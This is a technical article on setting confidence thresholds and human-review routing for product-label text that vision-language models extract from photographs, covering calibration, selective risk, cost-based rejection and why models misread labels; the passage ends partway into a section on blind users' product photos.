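# Confidence thresholds for publishing text that vision models read from product images

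## Reading a product image and deciding whether to publish

Shops and online marketplaces need a title, brand, size and other details for every item they list, and much of that information is on the packaging. Some extract it from a photograph using a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text prompt and writes text in reply. Software then turns the reply into a listing. Because VLMs sometimes misread labels, a common safeguard is to give each reading (the text the model outputs as the label's wording) a confidence score. Readings that reach a threshold are published automatically, and a person checks the rest. This rule, called a confidence gate, works only to the extent that wrong readings get lower scores than right ones.

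### From photograph to listing

In an invented example, a seller photographs a bottle of cleaning spray from a brand called SHIFT. The label curves away from the camera and light reflects off the F. The model reads "SHIT", the reading passes the confidence threshold, and the shop publishes "SHIT Citrus Cleaner, 500 ml".

The shop sends the model the photograph and a prompt that lists the fields to fill in. *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026), a benchmark for industrial products, uses a prompt of this kind. The model must extract property-value pairs that the images support and return them in JSON, a text format that software can parse. The prompt mentions labels, nameplates and certification marks as places to look. For the bottle, the model returns a brand, a title and a size. The title repeats the brand, so the misread word appears in both fields, and a reviewer who corrects only the brand field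 leaves the error in the title.

*Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, describes OPAL, an eBay model that turns a seller's photograph into a title and fields such as brand and type. OPAL pre-fills the form and the seller looks it over, so a person can see every field before it is published. With a gate, high-scoring fields skip this review. If the shop's threshold is 0.85 and the brand reading scores 0.88, nobody looks at the bottle before its title goes live.

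Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells the same arrangement for documents. *Amazon Textract features* advises customers to set a confidence threshold, accept the values above it automatically and send the rest to human review. AWS also lets customers request human review when an expected field is missing, which is sensible because a field the software never found has no score to compare with the threshold.

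### How a VLM differs from an OCR engine

Classical optical character recognition (OCR) engines read text from images long before VLMs existed, and their scores never proved that a reading was correct. An OCR engine locates the words in an image and matches their shapes to characters, and this matching produces a score for each character or word. Tesseract, an open-source engine, gives each word a score out of 100. In a sample of its output in Tesseract's *Command Line Usage*, the Portuguese word "salta" gets 92. So does "preguigoso.", a misreading of "preguiçoso", while the correctly read "o" gets only 83.

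A VLM is built differently. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a connector that translates those features into a form the language model accepts, and the language model that writes the reply. The reply depends on both the image and the model's language prior, which is the expectation it learned from text about which words are likely. A VLM shown the typo "prbolem" will often return "problem". According to Lee and colleagues, traditional engines have essentially no such prior and transcribe what is there.

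The resulting errors can be hard to spot. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic, and found that the VLMs could produce fluent text that the page did not support. "SHIT" is fluent in this sense because it is an English word that a spell-checker would pass.

### Three ways to score a reading

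A VLM returns text without a confidence score. A shop that wants to use a confidence threshold to decide what to publish has three main ways to get a score.

Token probability uses numbers from inside the model. A VLM writes in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, a syllable or a single letter. Before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. Suppose the model writes the brand as "SH", "I" and "T", with probabilities 0.98, 0.97 and 0.72. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of when VLMs should decline to answer questions about text in images, combine such numbers with a geometric mean:

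$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The bottle scores 0.88. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) uses the ordinary mean, which would give the bottle 0.89. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), a study of models that control robots, lists the minimum as another possibility, which would give it 0.72.

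The choice matters here because the missing F has no token of its own, so any doubt about it can show up only in the probability of the "T" that the model wrote instead. Averaging that probability with those of other tokens makes the doubt harder to detect. The effect is larger over a whole title, where averaging the same 0.72 with nine tokens at 0.99 would give 0.96.

Not every shop can get these probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor reports, quoting an error message, that reasoning models do not support them. In another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got the probabilities for plain text but an empty list after asking for structured fields, the format a listing needs. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer on Google's forum reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them,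 although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These are users' reports about particular models, and vendors can change what their models return at any time.

Verbalized confidence is the figure a model writes when the shop asks how sure it is, so the shop needs no access to the model's internals. Ferdous asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and divided it by 100. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a study of automated annotation in e-commerce, includes a prompt that uses a scale from 1 to 5 for judging a product's main image. A 5 means the information is complete and unambiguous, and 3 or below counts as low confidence. The model must also pick a reason from a list, which includes a conflict between the image and the product text.

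Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the same reading. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, queried each document five times and took the fraction of answers that matched the most common one. If five passes over the bottle return "SHIT" four times and "SHIFT" once, the score is 4/5, or 0.80. Yao and colleagues instead give partial credit for matching characters. "SHIFT" differs from "SHIT" by one letter in five, so if that pass counts as 0.8 of a match, the score rises to 0.96. Partial credit is a poor fit for brand names, where a single letter can be the entire error. Both versions also fail on systematic errors, which the model repeats on every pass. If all five passes return "SHIT", the score is 1 even though the reading is wrong.

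With a threshold of 0.85, the same misreading meets different fates:

| Score for the reading "SHIT" | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, geometric mean | 0.88 | Published |
| Token probability, lowest token | 0.72 | Sent to review |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.95 | Published |
| Self-consistency, exact match | 0.80 | Sent to review |
| Self-consistency, by character | 0.96 | Published |

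### Calibration

A score of 0.88 means an 88% chance of being right only if the score is well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. It found that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated and often overconfident, though *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some families of image classifiers that were both accurate and well calibrated. Those networks chose a category from a fixed list, so neither result transfers directly to a VLM that writes out a brand name, which is a more open-ended task.

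The usual summary number is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the readings into $M$ bins by score and compares, in each bin $B_m$, the share of correct readings with the average score:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The symbol $|B_m|$ stands for the number of readings in the bin, and $n$ for the number overall. For 1,000 invented readings in three bins:

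| Score range | Readings | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 700 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.084 |

The ECE is 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, which is the bin a gate publishes from, and the scores there are too high. ECE counts a gap the same way whether scores are too high or too low. In the bottom bin the scores are too low, which causes some unnecessary reviewing but puts no bad listings online.

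A score can have a low ECE and still not be useful. A model that reads 90% of labels correctly and reports 0.90 every time is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would publish everything and one of 0.95 would publish nothing. Ferdous warns about this case and recommends measuring discrimination as well.

### Coverage, risk and discrimination on ten readings

Discrimination is how well a score separates correct readings from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Here are ten invented readings in order of score.

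| Printed | Reading | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORDAL | NORDAL | 0.98 | Yes |
| VELTA | VELTA | 0.96 | Yes |
| MARLOWE | MARLOW | 0.94 | No |
| 500 ml | 500 ml | 0.93 | Yes |
| PINE & CO | PINE & CO | 0.91 | Yes |
| SHIFT | SHIT | 0.88 | No |
| KOBRI | KOBRI | 0.82 | Yes |
| TARNWELL | TARNWELL | 0.74 | Yes |
| BRYNE | BRYCE | 0.61 | No |
| ZUUM | ZUUM | 0.55 | Yes |

Seven readings are right and three are wrong, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong reading. The right reading scores higher in 2 of the 7 pairs with MARLOW, 4 of the 7 with SHIT and 6 of the 7 with BRYCE. The AUROC is therefore 12/21, or about 0.57.

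The other two measures depend on where the threshold sits. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define them for a classifier that may answer "don't know", which in a shop means a task in the review queue. Coverage is the share of readings that the shop publishes without review. Selective risk is the error rate among those. With $c$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold:

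$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(c \ge t), \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid c \ge t)$$

At 0.85 the gate passes six readings, two of them wrong, which gives 60% coverage and 33% selective risk. Publishing all ten without a gate would give an error rate of 30%, so this gate makes the published listings slightly worse on average, and the four readings it sends to a person include only one mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.90 gives 50% coverage and 20% risk. At 0.95 the risk is zero, but the shop publishes only two readings and pays someone to check the other eight. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calls selective accuracy meaningless without the coverage beside it, and the 0.95 result is an example because its zero risk is based on only two readings.

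A gate depends more on how the scores rank the readings than on their literal values. Halving every score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.57, and a threshold of 0.425 would publish the same six readings. Calibration matters when someone picks a threshold at face value, expecting 0.95 to mean one error in twenty. The alternative is to choose the threshold from labelled examples to keep the risk under a set limit.

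It also matters whether errors are counted per field or per listing. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) decides field by field, accepting as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a cap. But a buyer sees the whole listing. If three fields each have a 2% chance of error and the errors are independent, about 6% of listings contain at least one error.

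### Wrong readings and offensive readings

Selective risk, as computed above, treats MARLOW and SHIT as one error each. A shop would not.

The misreading MARLOW is harmless or nearly so. The listing looks careless and may be harder to find in a search until the seller complains and someone fixes it. SHIT is offensive and can do damage within minutes of going live. A good confidence score helps with both misreadings, but it doesn't reflect how much more serious the second one is. The shop has to account for severity itself, by giving some errors more weight or by counting them separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends reporting the rate of critical errors among automatically accepted items. For the ten readings, that rate is one in six at a threshold of 0.85.

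When a model correctly reads "SHIT HAPPENS" on a novelty mug, the reading deserves a high confidence score. The better the score measures reading accuracy, the more reliably the mug will pass the gate. Whether the shop wants that title on its site depends on its content rules, which a measure of reading accuracy can't replace.

A list of blocked words would stop both the mug and the bottle but miss MARLOW. Whoever reviews the blocked items could not tell from the list that the bottle's label was misread and the mug's is rude. The shop would need to correct the bottle's title and decide whether it sells items like the mug. A shop worried about all of these cases needs to check the words as well as set a threshold for the score.

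### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show whether a gate would have caught the misread bottle. Theory shows when a threshold can cap selective risk. Laboratory experiments alter or degrade printed text to learn why models misread it. Calibration studies compare scores with the actual rate of correct readings, and threshold tests measure how much a shop could publish at a given risk. Accounts of deployed listing systems record what companies built and what went wrong. Studies of reviewers also matter, because BRYCE in the review queue does no harm only if the reviewer notices the mistake.

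Some of the closest evidence comes from business documents. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Jin and colleagues tested their gate on invoices and advertising order forms. Software can check whether a total or a date is in its usual place on these documents, but the position of a brand name on a bottle is much less predictable. For the main results, the models received only text that an OCR engine had already extracted, so those results are informative about gates but provide little evidence about misread labels.

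## What a confidence threshold can guarantee in theory

Long before VLMs existed, engineers worked out when a machine should decline to read something. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studies the recognition of characters corrupted by worn printing or noisy equipment. The designer assigns a penalty to each outcome, including a refusal to answer, and looks for the system with the lowest expected penalty. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for refusing and relates the error rate to the refusal rate. A shop can set its confidence threshold by the same reasoning, sending text to a human reviewer where Chow's system would refuse to answer.

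### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs $r$, a published misreading costs $e$, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If a reading has probability $p$ of being correct, publishing it costs $(1-p)e$ on average, while reviewing it costs $r$. Publishing is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,e < r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{r}{e}$$

If a review costs 50 cents and a wrong brand name like MARLOW costs the shop 5 dollars in complaints and corrections, the threshold is 1 − 0.50/5, or 0.90. If publishing "SHIT Citrus Cleaner" costs 5,000 dollars in apologies and lost business, the threshold is 0.9999. Text isn't worth reviewing if a mistake in it would cost less than the review. If reviewers miss some mistakes, a review is less valuable and the threshold is lower.

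Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state Chow's rule in its usual form. An error carries a penalty of 1, a refusal carries a penalty of $c$, and the machine refuses if the probability $p$ that its best answer is right is $1-c$ or less. They point out that the exact value of $p$ isn't needed. The shop only needs to know which side of the threshold $p$ falls on. With a threshold of 0.90, for example, a reading goes live whether $p$ is 0.93 or 0.97. They also warn that $p$ can be hard to estimate with deep neural networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) says that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals if the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

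### Checking a threshold of 0.9999

Checking whether readings with a confidence score of 0.9999 are right 9,999 times in 10,000 takes far longer than setting the threshold to that value.

Doctors face the same problem with rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that a record without a single complication in $n$ patients is still compatible with a complication rate as high as $3/n$. This "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval and works for $n$ above 30. To see where it comes from, let $b$ be the true error rate. The chance of $n$ readings in a row without an error is $(1-b)^n$, and setting that chance to 5% gives

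$$(1-b)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The shop therefore needs to check about 30,000 readings and find no mistakes to bound the error rate at 1 in 10,000. At 50 cents per reading, this costs 15,000 dollars. If the check found one mistake, the shop would need about 47,000 readings. The 0.90 threshold for errors that do little harm is much easier to check, because about 30 error-free readings bound the error rate at 10%.

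Even 30,000 readings without an error only bound the average error rate over everything the gate publishes, while the cost rule applies to each reading. Thousands of large, flat, well-lit labels can keep that average low even if a small group of readings is usually wrong.

### Why calibration is not enough

Even a perfectly calibrated score may not help the shop decide which readings to publish, because calibration only describes averages. Suppose a model gives all 1,000 readings a score of 0.95, and 950 of them are right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the correct readings from the 50 mistakes. With a threshold of 0.90, the shop publishes everything, and the mistakes cost 250 dollars at 5 dollars each. With a threshold of 0.9999, it reviews all 1,000 readings for 500 dollars.

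If a score is 1 for every correct reading and 0 for every wrong one, the shop sends only the 50 wrong readings to review and pays 25 dollars. This score is also perfectly calibrated, so the entire saving comes from discrimination.

Recalibrating the first score wouldn't help. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves this for any correction $g$ that always maps a higher score to a higher score. For a threshold $\tau$ on the corrected scores, the readings that pass are

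$$\{i : g(c_i) \ge \tau\} = \{i : c_i \ge g^{-1}(\tau)\}$$

Halving every score, as in the earlier example of ten readings, is one such correction. Such corrections don't change the available combinations of coverage and selective risk, or the AUROC.

Shen's experiments show that confidence scores can be well calibrated and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Eleven small language models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. On school science questions, the smallest Gemma 3 model was right about a quarter of the time but had an ECE of 0.687, because its stated confidence was far too high. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the stated scores to the observed rate of correct answers, cut the ECE to 0.030, but the AUROC was still 0.516, barely better than chance. A larger Gemma model answered 89% of the questions correctly, with an AUROC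 of 0.509. These were text questions, so the figures don't carry over to product labels, but the proof holds for any score.

Some corrections can make a gate slightly worse. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with the values of a step function that never decreases, so different scores can become equal, leaving fewer places to set a threshold. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of about 20 distinct scores to about five, and in the worst cases to one.

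To publish more at the same risk, a shop has to change how its confidence scores rank the readings. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reaches this conclusion and calls for scores trained to separate easy cases from hard ones. It also notes that temperature scaling, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, can reorder cases slightly when applied to the full list of possible answers instead of to one final score. The gains are small. New evidence, such as a second reading from a close-up of the label, would probably help more with the misread bottle.

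### A rare offensive word

The difference between average accuracy and the chance that a single reading is correct matters most for rare words. Suppose a marketplace processes a million images. The brand name on 2,000 of them is one letter away from an offensive word, and the model misreads 1% of these names, or 20, as that word. Another 5 labels do contain the word, and the model reads all of them correctly.

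| Printed on the label | Images | Read as the offensive word |
|---|---|---|
| The offensive word | 5 | 5 |
| A brand one letter away | 2,000 | 20 |
| Anything else | 997,995 | 0 |

The model returns the offensive word 25 times and is right 5 times:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{offensive word}) = \frac{5}{5 + 20} = 0.20$$

This happens even though the model reads 99% of the lookalike brands without making this mistake. Labels with the real word are so rare that the 1% of lookalikes misread as the offensive word outnumber them four to one. For the reading to have a 0.9999 probability of being correct, the model could make this mistake on at most about one in 4 million lookalikes.

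Calibration statistics barely register the problem. Say the model gives all million readings a score of 0.95 and the rest of them are right 95% of the time. For the 25 offensive readings, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.75. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) analyses a model with this structure, well calibrated on one group and badly off on another, and finds that the overall calibration error is roughly the gap in the bad group times that group's share of the data. Here that comes to

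$$0.75 \times \frac{25}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00002$$

A calibration report with three decimal places would show an error of 0.000.

A labelled sample is unlikely to reveal the problem either. A random sample of 1,000 readings has about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 25. The expensive sample of 30,000 would miss all of them 47% of the time. The offensive misreadings might not even violate the error limit. Twenty in a million is 1 in 50,000, so a shop could publish all 20 and still meet a limit of 1 error in 10,000 across all its listings.

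### Routing by content

The remedy follows from the cost rule once the cost of an error depends on what the reading says. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the relative cost of refusing varies from item to item. For a shop, the review costs the same each time and the cost of a mistake varies with the published word $w$:

$$t(w) = 1 - \frac{r}{e(w)}$$

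The threshold is 0.90 for "MARLOW" and 0.9999 for "SHIT". In principle, a very good score could separate the 5 genuine labels from the 20 misreadings and allow the shop to publish them automatically. To verify that it does so at 0.9999, the shop would need about 30,000 error-free readings of the offensive word. At 25 readings per million images, that would take at least 1.2 billion images. No shop will do this for one word, so the practical rule is to send any reading that contains a word on a list of offensive terms to a person, whatever its score. All other readings go through the ordinary gate.

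In the example, reviewing the 25 readings costs 12.50 dollars and prevents 20 mistakes, which would cost 100,000 dollars at 5,000 dollars each. The 5,000-dollar estimate doesn't have to be accurate, because review pays for itself if a mistake costs more than about 63 cents.

*Calibrated Selective Classification* also supports removing a whole group of predictions. In its example, abstaining on the badly calibrated group brings the calibration error of the remaining predictions to zero. Offensive readings are unusually easy to remove as a group because software can recognize them from the text alone.

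A list misses ordinary misreadings like MARLOW and any offensive word that nobody added to it. It also misses errors in the opposite direction, such as a "SHIT HAPPENS" mug that the model reads as "SHIFT HAPPENS". A real list will also flag some harmless product names, but reviewing them would be affordable. If it flagged 5,000 harmless readings in the million, the reviews would add 2,500 dollars.

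### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

Many shops would struggle to put a price on an ordinary error. Geifman and El-Yaniv raise this objection to the cost model, asking how anyone would price an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Their method instead lets the user set a maximum error rate, then looks for the lowest threshold that meets it.

The selection with guaranteed risk algorithm starts with a trained model, a confidence score and a set of labelled examples. It sorts the examples by score and tries a threshold in the middle. From the number of errors among the accepted examples, it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is under the chosen limit, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each threshold it tries adds a chance that the calculated bound is below the true error rate, so the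 algorithm divides the permitted chance of failure among all of them. In a test on small photographs in ten categories, it accepted about 79% of the images with an error limit of 1%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the search into a series of statistical tests. Applied to a shop, their method has five steps:

1. Collect a calibration set, which is a random sample of readings whose correct text people have established.
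2. Choose an error budget $\alpha$, the highest acceptable selective risk, and a failure probability $\delta$, the acceptable chance that the procedure picks a threshold that breaks the budget.
3. List the candidate thresholds, and decide the order of testing before looking at the calibration results. The natural order runs from strict to lenient.
4. Test each threshold in turn. The starting assumption is that its true error rate is over budget, and the shop rejects this assumption only if the sample contains surprisingly few errors.
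5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The test in step 4 is an exact binomial calculation. If $n$ calibration readings reach the threshold and $k$ of them are wrong, the p-value is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors when the true rate sits exactly at the budget:

$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The threshold passes if $p$ is no larger than $\delta$. Here is an invented calibration set of 2,000 readings, with a budget of 2% and a failure probability of 5%:

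| Threshold | Readings that reach it | Errors | Error rate in sample | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.013 | Passes |
| 0.95 | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 0.021 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.126 | Fails |
| 0.85 | 1,500 | 36 | 2.4% | – | Not tested |

The shop uses 0.95 and publishes about 40% of its readings. The 0.90 threshold fails even though its error rate in the sample is under 2%. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, a sample this good would still turn up about one time in eight, so luck can't be ruled out.

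Testing in a fixed order needs much less data than the common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With four candidates, each p-value would have to be at most 0.0125, and none of these thresholds would pass. But the first threshold in a fixed order can be too strict. If only 50 readings reached it, it would fail even with no errors, and the procedure would stop before testing any useful threshold. In their demonstration, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that fewer than 25 examples reached. With a 2% budget and a 5% failure probability, a shop should start at a threshold that at least 149 readings reach, because a threshold with fewer cannot pass.

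With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold has a true selective risk of at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score, but if the score separates correct from incorrect readings poorly, the shop may have very little text to publish, or no threshold may pass.

Small calibration sets also limit what a shop can publish. Shen used a closely related binomial test with 200 calibration questions per task. At a 20% error budget, only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task received a threshold, and at 10% none did.

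*Learn then Test* can also enforce several budgets at once, so a shop could in principle set a separate one for offensive misreadings, but the sample is far too small for this. Even if the 800 readings that reached 0.95 included no offensive misreadings, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as 3/800, or 3,750 per million. The true rate in the rare-word example was 20 per million. If the shop set a budget tight enough to be useful, no threshold would pass, and it would again have to route listed words to a person.

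*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends testing the chosen threshold once, on examples that played no part in the choice. If a shop keeps adjusting the threshold until the test result looks good, the test set becomes a second calibration set, without any correction for the repeated attempts.

### An average over all listings

A guarantee of at most 2% errors applies to the published readings as a whole. It allows 20,000 errors per million readings, however they are distributed across products. Suppose the model misreads SHIFT every time, and 500 of the shop's million published listings are for SHIFT bottles. All 500 would be wrong, but they would account for only a fortieth of the errors allowed.

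A guarantee that holds on average can fail for an entire group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial on related methods, gives the example of a system that always succeeds for group A, which makes up 90% of people, and always fails for group B. The system satisfies a 90% guarantee on average but is useless to everyone in B. According to the tutorial, a guarantee for every possible input is impossible in the most general case, but calibrating each group separately can provide guarantees for a fixed set of groups.

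*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small language models answering multiple-choice questions. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed after calibration, a single threshold exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. Even without a change, it exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, where the method should have allowed 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely reason is that their procedure tested 100 candidate thresholds and picked the most lenient one that passed, without correcting for the number of tests. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem.

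They then arranged the questions in a tree of groups, from all questions down to narrow categories, and set a threshold for each group. For two of the models, this eliminated every violation in 500 trials of the science questions. Salem and colleagues point out that, by the rule of three, this result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 0.6%. The group thresholds also reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

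A shop could group its readings by product category, photo quality or language. Grouping by brand rarely works, because each group needs enough examples. With a 2% error budget, a brand needs at least 149 error-free readings above its threshold, and a brand with 40 listings can't supply that many. Salem and colleagues drop groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples and apply a larger group's threshold to their members. That is reasonable for exam questions but wrong for offensive words, because the 25 readings in the rare-word example would again be judged by the general threshold. When a group is small and its errors are serious, a person needs to check its readings instead.

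### When new photographs differ from old ones

All these guarantees assume that new readings and the calibration set are independent draws from the same distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* gives the example of collecting calibration images in the morning and using the system in the afternoon, when the light has changed. A marketplace sees larger changes, such as a wave of new sellers with poor cameras or a new category full of curved, shiny bottles. Changing the model or the prompt also changes the scores. A threshold from one task may not work on another, and Shen recommends certifying each task separately.

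If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the shop knows how it changed, the shop can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new mix. The tutorial describes this for prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers meant to include the right one. When the change is gradual and unknown, the tutorial suggests using a rolling window of recent examples or giving older ones steadily less weight. Both leave less data. A window of 1,000 published readings can't bound the error rate below about 0.3%, even if all of them are correct.

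The most direct way to fix a gate is to label a fresh sample and choose the threshold again. Salem and colleagues found that targeted recalibration restored their guarantees after a change of prompt. The review queue can't provide this sample by itself, because it contains only readings that scored too low to publish or that a word list caught. To learn how often the gate publishes mistakes, the shop also has to pay people to check a random sample of the listings that nobody reviewed.

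## Experiments on why vision-language models misread labels

Experiments on VLMs help predict which labels a model is likely to misread, which a limit on the average error rate doesn't show. Models have trouble with names that look like misspelled words, and with labels that are blurry, cropped or sideways. In both cases they often return a plausible name that isn't on the package.

### From photograph to letters

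LLaVA-1.5, one of six models that Zhang (2026) tested in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, works with images of 336 by 336 pixels. Software shrinks each photograph to fit and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers.

Shrinking a photo can make small print unreadable. Suppose a photo is 3,000 pixels wide and each letter of the brand name is 60 pixels wide. After shrinking, a letter is less than 7 pixels wide, and two letters fit into one patch. A stroke that was 8 pixels thick, such as the bottom bar that distinguishes an E from an F, becomes less than one pixel thick. The Qwen models in Zhang's tests avoid some of this loss by adapting to the size of the image. A close-up of the label also helps, because each letter covers more of the picture.

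The connector passes the encoder's output to the language model, which writes the reading one token at a time. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, describe each step as

$$p(y_i \mid V, T, y_{<i}) = \text{softmax}\bigl(\text{logit}_\theta(y_i \mid V, T, y_{<i})\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is the converted image, $T$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ is the text written so far. The model, whose learned parameters are $\theta$, uses these to compute a raw score (a logit) for every possible next token $y_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The formula doesn't give the image a fixed weight, so if the earlier text makes one continuation very likely, weak evidence from the image may not change the result.

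### Weighing the image against the prior

Suppose a cleaning brand spells its name FRESSH, with two S's. The photo is slightly blurry, and the image alone favours FRESSH over FRESH by 3 to 1. In the text the model learned from, FRESH is far more common, so the language prior favours it by 100 to 1. If these are the only two candidates, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{FRESH})}{P(\text{FRESSH})} = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{100}{1} \approx 33.3, \qquad P(\text{FRESH}) = \frac{33.3}{34.3} \approx 0.97$$

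The model returns the wrong name with 97% confidence, although the image pointed to the right one. The photo would have to be much clearer to reverse the result:

| Image favours FRESSH by | Probability of FRESH | Probability of FRESSH |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 9% | 91% |

The 97% would be justified if FRESH were 100 times as common as FRESSH on the labels the model reads. But the prior comes from general text, where the brand's spelling rarely appears. If the shop stocks as many products labelled FRESSH as FRESH, the prior odds should be 1 to 1, and the correct probability of FRESH is only 25%. A threshold of 0.95 would then publish the model's reading of every photo like this one, and three quarters of those readings would be wrong.

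Repeated sampling wouldn't help much either, because five samples would all say FRESH about 86% of the time.

A real VLM doesn't multiply two numbers like this. Its training includes pictures with text, so the word probabilities it learns may fit product labels better than those learned from general text, especially for famous brands. That creates a different risk for lesser-known brands, because the model may be biased toward a famous name when the label shows an obscure one.

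### Altered words

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the prior by editing words in photographs. They changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", and the models still answered with the original words. They also compared real words with non-words on two public test sets, and concluded that models often rely on likely meanings instead of the letters in the image.

A doubled letter is easy to miss for purely visual reasons, so the edited signs don't prove that the prior caused the error. Liu and colleagues therefore looked inside the models. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. For each layer, they compared the probability of the first wrong token in a misreading with the probability of the token that should have been there:

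$$S = \frac{P_{\text{wrong}}}{P_{\text{wrong}} + P_{\text{right}}}$$

If the wrong token has a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.2, the score is 0.75. The researchers also measured how much of each layer's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the image) went to the area containing the text. In two models and three test sets, layers that gave less attention to the text tended to favour the wrong token more.

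This is a correlation, but Liu and colleagues also used it to try to correct errors. Their method finds the layer that attends most to the text and blends its internal state into the final layer's. This improved results by about 4% on TextHalu-Bench, their own benchmark. Blending balanced correcting errors on nonsense words with preserving real ones better than replacing the final state completely. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a shop that uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it.

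TextHalu-Bench has 1,730 samples, selected for features such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Some also have unusual fonts, low contrast or partly hidden text. Liu and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks contain mostly clear, meaningful words, which lets a model do well by guessing. A high score on them may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model reads a catalogue full of invented brand names. A shop should test a model on the oddest names in its own catalogue before relying on it to read them.

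### Product photographs by blind people

A misread package can lead a blind person to eat the wrong food or take the wrong medicine. Garg, Tang and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States, then tested four VLMs on product photographs blind people had taken (*It's trained by non-disabled people*, 2026).

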